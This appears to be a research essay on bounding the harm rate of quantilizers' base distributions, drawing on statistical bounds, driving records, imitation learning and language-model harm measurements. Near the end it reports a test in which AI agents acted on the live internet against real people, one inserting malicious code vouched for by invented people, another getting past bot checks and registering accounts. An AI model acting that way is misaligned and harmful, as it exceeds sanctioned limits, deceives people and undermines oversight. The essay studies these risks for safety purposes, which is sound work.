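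Kosoy's theorem covers a cumulative harm only if the state includes every part of the history on which the harm depends, because otherwise the penalty is not a function of the state. Designers can cover the skipped safety checks by adding a count of skips, which takes only 11 values. To cover the trading catastrophe, they would have to add the entire file, and the number of possible files doubles every minute. Designers must therefore know which features of the past could matter, even if they don't know how harmful each one is.

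### Counting corrupted states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* avoids compounding by having the agent make one random choice for the whole deployment. The paper studies agents that see a false reward in some states, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The designers know that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, but not which ones.

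The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and good states must be common, meaning that for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of states may have a true reward below δ.

1. Set the threshold at 1 − √f. At least a fraction √f of all states then qualify.
2. Corrupt states are at most a fraction f of the total, so they make up at most f/√f = √f of the qualifying ones.
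3. The agent therefore picks an uncorrupted state, with a true reward of at least 1 − √f, with probability at least 1 − √f. Its long-run average reward is at least (1 − √f)².

The base distribution here is uniform over states, the harm rate f is the fraction of states that are corrupt, and the quantile size is √f. If f is 0.1%, the agent falls short of the best possible average by at most about 0.06. Its chance of choosing a corrupt state rises from 0.1% to at most about 3.2%, but if it chooses one, it stays there permanently.

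The paper's simulations show this all-or-nothing risk. On a small grid with one corrupt tile and four good ones, the quantilizing agent averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold, while Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, averaged 0.009. The standard deviation over 100 runs was above 0.3.

With only one good tile, the average was 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 but 0.05 at 0.8, the value the formula recommends. Both thresholds admit the same two tiles, so the difference cannot be explained by the formula's assumption that good states are plentiful, although that assumption fails here. An even choice between the two tiles would average 0.45, so the program probably did not choose evenly.

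Staying in one good state is rarely possible outside such models. The paper shows that extending the method to sample among high-scoring policies can fail, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The harm rate can therefore depend on the unit being counted. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. Half of the states are corrupt, but if there are many actions, nearly all of them lead to the corrupt state.

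The proposed fix is to sample only among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. The resulting bound is weak when an agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states. The procedure also requires estimating the value of every stationary policy (a fixed rule for choosing an action from the current state), which the paper considers impractical.

The simpler result does not cover irreversible harm. It assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, and it measures average reward over unlimited time, which gives no weight to losses during the initial exploration. An agent that must visit every state before it chooses will also visit the catastrophic ones. The paper also assumes that the same states stay corrupt whatever the agent does. It leaves open the case in which the agent's own actions can corrupt the reward, as a long sequence of individually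 harmless steps could.

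## What harm rate can be ruled out by sampling the base distribution?

The most direct way to bound the base cost is to draw from the base distribution many times and check each draw for harm. If harms are rare, the operators will often find none, but a count of zero does not show that the harm rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths in their series of endoscopic operations.

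### When no draw does harm

Let p be the harm rate, and suppose that n independent draws all turn out harmless.

1. One draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The higher p is, the less likely a harm-free sample becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n when n is large.

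Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch and colleagues apply it to samples of more than 30. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* (Scholz, 2007) suggests samples of at least 100.

In a standard example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The 95% upper limit on the rate of serious reactions is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so these results don't rule out that the new one causes them ten times as often. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

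The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true rate, the method gives a limit below it in at most 5% of samples. Raising the confidence level increases the limit only moderately, from 3/n at 95% to 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%. The limit is also much less likely to be far too low than slightly too low. If the true rate were 6/n, twice the 95% limit, only about one sample in 400 would be harm-free.

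### When some draws do harm

If the sample contains x harms, the operators can use the Clopper–Pearson limit, named after the two statisticians who introduced it in 1934. It is the value of p at which a sample of n draws would contain x harms or fewer with probability 5%. For one harm, the equation is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

and for large n its solution is about 4.7/n. Two harms give 6.3/n and ten give 17/n.

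When x = 0, the same definition gives the rule of three. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) show in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that no other popular frequentist method gives this rule. The margin of error based on the normal distribution is zero when the count is zero, which would imply that harm is impossible.

The Clopper–Pearson method is called "exact" because its confidence never falls below the stated level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason. However, the limit is often higher than necessary, which Scholz accepts for accidents and other rare events.

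### How many draws a quantile size needs

Suppose again that the harm is a catastrophe and that we measure cost in catastrophes. A harm-free sample gives B = 3/n, and the rule q ≥ B/C becomes

n ≥ 3/(q × C).

With a budget of one catastrophe per ten thousand tasks and q = 0.01, the operators need 3 million harm-free draws. If they find one catastrophe, they need about 4.7 million draws for the same q.

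| q | Draws needed with no harm | Draws needed with one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.5 | 60,000 | 95,000 |
| 0.1 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 0.01 | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 0.001 | 30 million | 47 million |

With fewer than 30,000 draws, sampling alone can't justify even imitation under this budget. If a person takes ten minutes per task, 3 million tasks would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. A language model can produce that many outputs far more easily, but someone still has to check them. Importance sampling, which draws risky outputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling, can sometimes reduce the number of draws needed.

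The base distribution also has to be much safer than the limit the operators hope to establish. If its true harm rate is one per million, 3 million draws have only a 5% chance of being harm-free. At one per ten million, the chance is 74%.

Operators who find a harm may be tempted to keep sampling until the results support the bound they want. Suppose they draw 3 million samples and accept the base distribution if they find no harm. If they find exactly one, they continue to 4.74 million and accept if they find no more. At a true rate of one harm per million, they would wrongly accept the base distribution with probability 7.6% instead of 5%. They should therefore fix the stopping rule in advance and calculate the confidence for that rule.

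For a whole deployment, the required sample grows with the number of tasks. Substituting 3/n for the per-task bound b in the earlier rule, q ≥ Nb/D, gives n ≥ 3N/(q × D) for N tasks and a total budget D. If D is 0.01 expected catastrophes, the operators need 3,000 harm-free draws for every task they plan to run at q = 0.1, compared with 300 per task for imitation (q = 1).

Scholz notes that anyone who uses such a limit risks both the harm itself and the limit being wrong, and he knew of no research on how to reconcile these two risks. For a quantilizer, they can be combined if the operators set q = 3/(nC) and deploy it only after a harm-free sample. The sample is harm-free with probability of about e^(−np), and the quantilizer's expected cost is then at most p/q = npC/3. Multiplying the two shows that the expected cost of the whole procedure is at most about C/8, whatever the true harm rate.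 However, this average includes the cases in which a harm turns up and nothing is deployed, so a particular quantilizer that has passed the test may still have an expected cost above C.

### Adding what the designers already believe

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what people believed about the harm rate before sampling. It then updates the prior with the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend this approach in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average risk equal to the old agent's 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit was 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

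Most of that improvement came from the prior. Priors that are supposed to express ignorance don't remove this dependence, because they give different limits after a count of zero. Winkler and colleagues found that, for the same 167 patients, a family of such priors could give a limit anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%.

Suppose a quantilizer's designers have a prior equivalent to having already seen 2 million harm-free draws. They then need only 1 million more harm-free draws to bound the harm rate at one per million. But two-thirds of their evidence is a prior belief, which they have to defend as they would defend a sample.

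Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious limit can make later calculations less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their Bayesian estimate was 5.3%, so the conservative limit had made the illness look less likely. This problem doesn't arise with the rule for q, because overstating the harm rate always leads to a larger, and so more cautious, q.

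### From a harm rate to an expected cost

A count of harms limits how often they happen, but the base cost also depends on how bad they are. If S is a severity cap and harmless draws cost nothing, a harm-free sample gives

B = 3S/n, and so n ≥ 3S/(q × C).

Suppose the budget is $100 of expected hidden damage per task and no single action can do more than $1 million. With q = 0.01, the operators again need 3 million harm-free draws. If an action could do $10 million of damage, they would need 30 million draws.

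The operators have to get the severity cap S from outside the sample, for example from a limit on how much money the system can move. A harm-free sample has no severities to measure, and even if a sample includes harms, the worst of them may not be the worst possible. Without a cap, no number of draws can bound the average cost.

When harms differ widely in severity, counting them separately gives a much tighter bound. Suppose 3 million draws contain 3,000 minor harms, costing at most $10 each, and no major ones, which could cost up to $1 million each. The upper limit on the minor rate is about 0.00103, which contributes about one cent per draw. The upper limit on the major rate is one per million, which contributes $1. The base-cost bound is then $1.01, and a budget of $100 still allows a q of just over 0.01. If the operators counted all harms together and applied the $1 million cap to each,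 the bound would be about $1,030, and even imitating the base distribution would exceed the budget. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

### Correcting for missed harms

Suppose a check catches only a fraction d of the harms. The rate of *detected* harms is then d × p, and the rule of three limits that rate to 3/n. The limit on the harm rate itself is 3/(d × n), so the sample must satisfy

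n ≥ 3S/(d × q × C).

A check that catches half of the harms doubles the required sample from 3 million to 6 million, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 30 million.

The operators must also estimate d, for example by planting known harms among the draws and counting how many the check detects. If it detects 10 out of 20, the natural estimate is 0.5, but the 95% lower limit is about 0.30. To be safe, the operators should use the lower limit, which raises the sample to about 10 million. Even if the check detects all 20, the lower limit is only 0.86. The planted harms also have to be as hard to detect as the real ones. If the check can't detect some kind of harm at all, a larger sample won't reveal it.

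### Testing the quantilizer instead

The operators could skip the base distribution and test the quantilizer itself. The cost budget applies directly to its outputs, so the 1/q factor disappears and they need only

n ≥ 3/C

harm-free outputs. For a budget of one in ten thousand, that is 30,000 instead of 3 million.

Best-of-100 needs 100 base draws for each output, so 30,000 outputs require 3 million draws, but only the 30,000 selected outputs need checking. If the proxy utility is chosen in advance, checking those outputs gives the same limit on the system's harm rate as checking all 3 million draws.

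Checking all the draws gives a limit that holds for every proxy utility, including any written later. It also covers every quantile size, since the bound for any q is B/q. A test of the quantilizer covers only the proxy utility and q tested. Even raising q from 1% to 10% would require a new test, because the worst actions might rank below the top 1% but within the top 10%.

Designers who test many candidates and keep one that passes must also allow for candidates that pass by luck. With 20 candidates, each needs about 60,000 harm-free outputs to keep the overall chance of a wrong acceptance at 5%. That comes to 1.2 million checks, still fewer than the 3 million for the base sample. Beyond about 44 candidates, the base sample requires fewer checks.

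Sampling the base distribution also lets operators bound the harm from optimized actions before carrying any out. This matters most when harm shows up only after someone acts. If the samples are records of what people have already done, the test causes no further harm. The advantage is smaller if operators have to carry out the base actions just for the test. At a harm rate p, 3 million base actions cause 3 million × p catastrophes on average, and by the 1/q guarantee, 30,000 actions from a 0.01-quantilizer cause at most the same average number.

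That guarantee assumes the quantilizer is built correctly. A base sample can't reveal the sampling and approximation errors that Carey identified, but a test of the finished system includes their effects. Operators who can test safely therefore have reason to sample the base distribution first and then test the finished system.

### Independent draws and matching conditions

All these sample sizes assume independent draws. Suppose the 3 million draws are 3,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and that each prompt either always leads to the harm or never does. The sample then contains only 1,000 independent observations, and the limit is 0.3% instead of one per million. Records from a few people have the same weakness if some people are much more careless than others.

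The situations in the test must also be as common there as they will be in use. Scholz describes p as a risk in future operations "under the same set of conditions". If conditions change, the operators can correct the limit when they know by how much. Let w be the largest factor by which any type of situation becomes more common in use than it was in the test. The base harm rate in use is then at most w times the rate in the test, by the same argument that limits a quantilizer's cost to 1/q times the base cost. The required sample becomes

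n ≥ 3wS/(d × q × C).

If emergencies make up 0.1% of the test and 1% of the deployment, and nothing else becomes more than ten times as common, w is 10 and the number of draws needed rises from 3 million to 30 million. If a situation occurs in deployment but never in the test, w is infinite and no sample is large enough.

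## Can the human record bound the harm rate of a policy that imitates people?

Human behaviour is an attractive base distribution because people have already produced samples from it. A large profession can complete 3 million tasks in a week.

There is also a reason to expect demonstrations to be good in Carey's sense, meaning that their base cost is low. Designers should know about the mistakes people often make and can penalise them in the proxy utility, so the mistakes that stay hidden should be rare. This argument works only for mistakes that people notice and regard as mistakes.

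MIRI warns that a quantilizer's performance depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution. "What a person would do" specifies it only loosely, because harm rates vary with the person and the task.

### Road deaths as a base rate

Harm from driving is unusually well recorded. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. With so many deaths, chance variation in the count is only about 1%.

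No test of a new system comes close to that precision. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Measuring a rate that low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 to cover the second. Fleets have since grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in June 2026 that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the first distance would take about 16 months and the second about 42 years.

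In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) calls the questions behind this calculation crude and complains that it ignores aerospace work from almost 25 years earlier. His complaint is about the framing and doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Suppose designers could build a perfect imitator of the average American driver and used it as the base distribution for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which ranks complete trips by how quickly they reach the destination. The guarantee would allow up to 109 deaths per 100 million miles. If such cars drove every mile that Americans drive, that limit would come to about 3.3 million deaths a year. The true figure could be far lower, but speeding shortens trips and also kills people, so this proxy utility would favour some of the most dangerous driving in the base distribution.

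If operators want the system to be as safe as the average driver, the harm rate they can allow equals the base distribution's harm rate, so q = 1. To use q = 0.01 with the same limit, they would need a base distribution with a hundredth of the average driver's death rate.

Choosing better drivers to imitate does not come close to that. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. These shares can overlap, and the factor does not always cause the crash. But even if excluding drunk, distracted and tired drivers cut the death rate by the sum of these shares, 53.5%, the smallest permissible q would still be about 0.47.

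### Which drivers, on which roads?

A national average also combines groups with very different rates. Motorcyclists die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles, some 20 times the overall rate. At q = 0.01, the guarantee for an imitator of motorcyclists would be at most one death per 43,000 miles.

Car drivers' crash rates also vary by place. Waymo publishes human benchmarks for the cities where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. In the edition with data through December 2025, human drivers have 0.22 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles overall, 0.10 in Phoenix and 0.43 in San Francisco. With a budget of one such crash per million miles, q can be as low as 0.10 using the Phoenix rate but must be at least 0.43 using the San Francisco rate. An operator who used the Phoenix q in San Francisco could have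 up to 4.3 times as many of these crashes as the budget allows.

Base rates change over time too. In 2024 the national death rate was about 1.20 per 100 million miles, 10% above the 2013 figure, so a q chosen with no margin in 2013 would have been too small by 2024.

Less serious harms are also easy to undercount. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. If a third of injury crashes are missing from the record, the true rate is 1.5 times the recorded one, and the smallest permissible q rises by the same factor.

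Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for injuries of any severity, but not to its benchmark for serious injuries. Leaving it out makes human drivers look safer. That is cautious when the aim is to show that driverless cars are safer than people, but dangerous when the aim is to choose q, because it makes the base-cost bound too low.

The human record and the system's record must also include the same kinds of events. Companies with driverless cars have had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. IIHS examined 736 crashes and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. After this correction, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. That result is weak evidence about deaths, since average human drivers would cause only about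 0.5 deaths over the same distance.

Operators can't avoid these problems by imitating one excellent driver either. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year for fifty years drives 500,000 miles. Even if nobody dies in that time, the 95% upper limit on the driver's death rate is six per million miles, about 550 times the national rate. Getting a low limit requires pooling many drivers' records, and the limit then applies to the pool as a whole, including its worst drivers.

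### Deliberate harm and new powers

Few tasks have a record as good as driving's, which includes a fairly complete count of the worst harms and a reliable estimate of how often people drive. But even a good accident record can omit the harms that matter most for a quantilizer.

The human record can omit deliberate harm. Suppose a firm's accountants make a serious slip in one set of accounts per 1,000 and commit fraud in another one per 1,000, but the firm's error log includes only the slips. The proxy utility is reported profit. Slips are as likely to lower profit as to raise it, so selecting by profit has little effect on how often they occur. If all the fraudulent accounts rank in the top 1%, however, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces fraud 10% of the time. An estimate of the harm rate from the log would be 0.001, half the true rate, and would leave out fraud, the harm that selection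 amplifies most. Fraud is also harder to count than slips because the people responsible hide it.

Human records also reflect what people had the power to do. MIRI suggests that a very capable quantilizer is unlikely to seize control of resources if such plans are bizarre under its base distribution. People very rarely seize vast resources, but most never have the chance. For a system that has the chance, the relevant rate is how often people would seize those resources given the same chance, and for most powers there is too little history to tell.

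New powers can raise the base cost even if behaviour stays the same. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong amount in one payment out of 10,000 and cannot send more than $10,000 at a time. The base cost is at most $1 per payment. If an imitator makes the same errors at the same rate but can send up to $10 million, its base cost can reach $1,000 per payment. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's bound rises from $100 to $100,000. The clerk's record supports the $100 bound only if the imitator has the clerk's payment limit.

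### The imitator can be far more dangerous than the human

The driving example assumed a perfect imitator. A real one is a learned model, and its errors can matter more than the human's.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. Suppose this distance between a human and an imitator is ε.

1. If the human's harm rate is h, the imitator's is at most h + ε, because the harmful actions are one such set.
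2. A quantilizer based on the imitator therefore causes harm with probability at most (h + ε)/q.
3. For h = 0.000001, ε = 0.001 and q = 0.01, that is about 0.1. With a perfect imitator it would be 0.0001.

In the worst case, the imitator behaves exactly like the human, except that one time in 1,000 it takes a harmful action that the proxy utility ranks first. The quantilizer then takes that action about one time in ten.

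An error of this size is very hard to detect. Even a perfect judge, shown a single action that is equally likely to have come from the human or the imitator, would identify its source correctly only 50.05% of the time. Developers usually train an imitator to give high probability to the demonstrator's recorded actions, and this method is also insensitive to the error. In the worst case above, the imitator gives each of those actions 99.9% of its correct probability, which raises the average logarithmic loss by only 0.001.

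To keep the imitation error from dominating the bound, the designers need an ε of about one in a million, as small as the human harm rate. They could sample the imitator and look for harm, but 3 million harmless outputs would bound its harm rate at one per million without using the human record.

For costs rather than harm rates, the bound becomes (k + εS)/q, where k is the human's base cost and S is the severity cap. Without a cap, total variation gives no bound, because the imitator's extra probability could fall on an action of any cost.

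A bound on the density ratio between the imitator and the human would be much more useful. If the imitator takes no action more than twice as often as the human does, its harm rate is at most 2h, and the quantilizer's is at most 2h/q, or 0.0002 in the example, without any severity cap. But establishing this bound requires evidence about every action the human almost never takes, and ordinary demonstrations contain almost no such evidence.

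### Errors over many steps

Imitation errors also accumulate over a long task. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews earlier results on this, including a 2010 theorem by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. If an imitator errs with probability ε per action in the situations the human normally meets, its expected errors over T steps can grow as T²ε. The square arises because one early mistake can take the imitator into situations the human never faced, where it may get every later step wrong. A better training procedure reduces this to Tε if the imitator can approximately recover from its mistakes.

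For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the Tε bound holds without that condition. The imitator follows the human's path until its first mistake, and the probability of any mistake in T steps is at most Tε. This bound is still weak. With 20 steps and ε = 0.001, it is 0.02. For a quantilizer that selects among complete tasks with q = 0.01, the bound is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

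The earlier theorems also assume that the environment resets. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car. A cost budget usually has to cover irreversible harm, so their own theorem allows an environment that never resets.

### An imitator that asks when unsure

Cohen and colleagues' imitator starts with a finite or countable list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability. It learns while it acts, in four steps:

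1. It updates the probability of each model using the actions the demonstrator has chosen so far.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps those it takes seriously. A model qualifies if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
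4. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, which we can call θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Their example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. At one point, the models still under consideration assigned one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest estimate, 0.11. Over 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which required a recommendation, the imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

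Step 3 supplies the kind of ratio bound a quantilizer needs. If the true model is in the imitator's set of plausible models, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own. Asking the demonstrator adds θ times the demonstrator's probability. The imitator's total probability for any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, and never more than double. For a single decision, this gives the 2h/q bound above.

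But these small excesses multiply over a long run. If θ stays at 0.01 for 1,000 steps, a sequence can become about 21,000 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰) times as likely as under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking declines over time, but slowly enough that the excess can still become very large.

Their main safety theorem concerns any bad event that the demonstrator would cause with probability p within t steps. Let w be the prior probability of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions, and define

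N = t² × |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³ and M = N/(27p).

The probability that the bad event happens while the true model remains among those taken seriously is then at most

N/(ln M − 3 ln ln(1 + M^(1/3)))³.

The bound approaches zero as p does. Events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator therefore remain unlikely under the imitator, however severe they are. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage over theorems that assume a limited loss. They argue that a rise in probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, although the two changes are almost equal in total variation.

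But the bound falls only with the cube of a logarithm, which is too slow to be useful for the probabilities in this section. In a very favourable case, with one decision, two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, N is 960,000. For an event with p equal to one in a million, the formula then gives an upper bound of 164 on the probability. The bound drops below 1 only when p is below about 10⁻⁴³.

The theorem also gives no protection if the true model is excluded from consideration, which happens with probability at most α/w, or 10% in this example. To reduce that limit to one in a million, the designers would have to make α a millionth of w, but N grows with 1/α³, so the main bound would become far worse.

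Actual performance may be much better than these formulas suggest. In the restaurant example, the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight, yet the imitator needed only a few hundred answers. The theorem shows that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but it does not give a harm rate from which to calculate q.

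It also depends on three assumptions:

- *The true model is on the list.* Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They think a good approximation might be enough but do not prove it.
- *The designers choose α well.* It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, and the paper has no general method for estimating w.
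- *Nothing depends on who chose the action.* A client who reacts differently to advice from a machine would violate this condition. So would a demonstrator who grows careless because the imitator now handles the routine cases.

Experiments offer some support for having an imitator ask the demonstrator when it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues cite several in which the imitator asks when it expects to make an error or when an ensemble of models disagrees. These imitators needed few demonstrations and kept their losses small, but all worked in environments that restart.

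### Does a good imitator leave anything to select from?

Accurate imitation can also leave a quantilizer with almost nothing to select from, because a very good predictor of one person may assign nearly all its probability to a single action in a given situation. A less accurate predictor spreads its probability more widely, but the spread may reflect the predictor's errors rather than anything the person might do.

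Suppose the predictor gives X a probability of 0.999, leaving 0.001 for everything else. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then still does X at least 90% of the time. To avoid X altogether, it needs q of 0.001 or less. But if the imitator's ε is also 0.001, every alternative to X could be an imitation error, so a quantilizer that avoids X could be choosing entirely from those errors.

The objection is strongest for short, simple decisions, because a person's long answers are much harder to predict. Even if the predictor gives the most likely next word a probability of 0.99 at every step, the most likely 500-word answer has a probability of only about 0.7%. A quantilizer that ranks whole answers therefore has many to choose from, though some will differ only in wording.

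For decisions with less natural variety, designers could vary the circumstances. People often fail to pursue a good plan only because it never occurred to them. A predictor could estimate what the person would do after seeing the options in a different order, reading a few random words or sitting in a slightly colder room. Some of these changes would corrupt the decision, as a colder room would if the person were choosing whether to wear a jacket. The variations also weaken the link to the human record, and the base-cost bound must rise to allow for any circumstances they make more common.

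The person could instead list ten acceptable options and choose one at random. That would add variety, but the record covers only the options that people actually take. Some designers might prefer not to imitate people and instead give more probability to actions with less impact on the world. They would then have to justify the base-cost bound from their measure of impact, since accident records would no longer apply.

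Imitating a randomly chosen member of a profession fits the evidence better, because accident records usually describe groups. It also gives the quantilizer more to select from, since different people make different choices. But the base distribution then includes the actions of careless and dishonest members. If those actions score well, the quantilizer will select them more often than one would expect from the profession's average harm rate.

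## Can the harm rate of a pretrained language model be bounded?

A language model learns to predict text that many people wrote, so it can serve as a ready-made imitator of them. It is more convenient than a record of human actions because operators can sample from it under any prompt, as many times as their computing resources allow. It also computes a probability for every possible next token, so operators can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to get the exact probability that the model gives that answer, which nobody can calculate for a person.

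If the designers use the model itself as the base distribution, they don't have to show that it imitates people accurately, and the bound no longer includes the imitation error ε. But human accident records are then no longer evidence about the base cost, so the designers have to measure that cost on the model.

### Raw models, assistants and agents

A *raw pretrained model* only continues text. An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training to answer requests and refuse harmful ones. An *agent* uses tools over many steps, and developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. All three can come from the same pretrained network, but a harm rate measured on one does not apply to the others.

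Raw models are the closest of the three to plain imitation, but published harm rates for them are scarce. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tested the raw and finished versions of two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Its headline figures measure how well the method forecast harmful behaviour across all four models, and they don't include a harm rate for the raw ones. A raw model also has no single harm rate, because the rate depends on whether the prompt begins, for example, a recipe or a threat.

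There is much more data on instruction-tuned models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' refusals. For each request, they first generated one "greedy" answer, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers from the model's probabilities. They used another model to judge whether each answer gave real help.

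| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test is of little use to a quantilizer's designers, because a greedy answer is not a draw from the base distribution. The last column is more useful, and it also gives the highest harm rate that best-of-10,000 could have had with these samples. If the scorer had ranked harmful answers first, best-of-10,000 with Llama-3.1-8B would have returned a harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

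These percentages count requests, not answers, so they give only a lower bound on the harm rate. If 74% of requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, at least 74 answers per million were harmful. With a budget of one harmful answer per ten thousand, q must be at least 0.74. The true rate is probably much higher. If the 1.6% of requests with a harmful greedy answer also draw a harmful answer half the time when sampled, they alone contribute 0.8% to the harm rate, and no q meets the budget. But most requests in ordinary use are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were like the ones tested and the rest drew no harmful answers, a rate of 0.8% would fall to eight per million, and q could be as low as 0.08.

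Drawing too few samples can also mislead designers choosing between models. When Angell and colleagues drew few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B after about 1,000 samples per request.

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a hacking challenge that it had carried out on simulated networks with seven models. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, which still allows a rate of up to 6.6% at 95% confidence.

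In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent got past four tests meant to keep out bots and registered accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, which can make a private machine reachable from the internet. Its attack failed only because its server used the wrong port. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

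An operator who would accept such behaviour in one run out of ten could not use Mythos 5 as a base distribution under these conditions at any q. But the conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left account details and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so any confidence interval calculated from the 122 runs is too narrow.

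The count may also be incomplete for earlier tests. AISI noticed the problem because one agent's traffic went through the Tor anonymity network, and has since been searching old evaluations for similar behaviour. It has scanned around 40,000 transcripts so far, according to iTnews.

Agents like these are also a poor starting point for a quantilizer because, by AISI's account, they took the unsanctioned actions to solve the challenge. If such an action worked, a proxy utility that rewarded solutions would rank it highly, and the 1/q bound would be close to tight. Reinforcement learning has already favoured actions that complete tasks, with no limit on how far it could raise the probability of a particular action, so knowing the harm rate of the raw model or of people doesn't bound the agent's.

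### Finding rare harms with an unsafe copy

Plain sampling can bound the harm rate of any of these systems, but the number of samples needed grows quickly as the rate falls. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model, sample from it, and correct for the difference between the two models.

Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x to a certain request, and let g(x) be the unsafe version's probability. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm rate for that request is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all answers. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

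harm rate = Σ g(x) × [p(x)/g(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the unsafe version. So if x₁ to xₖ are k such draws, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

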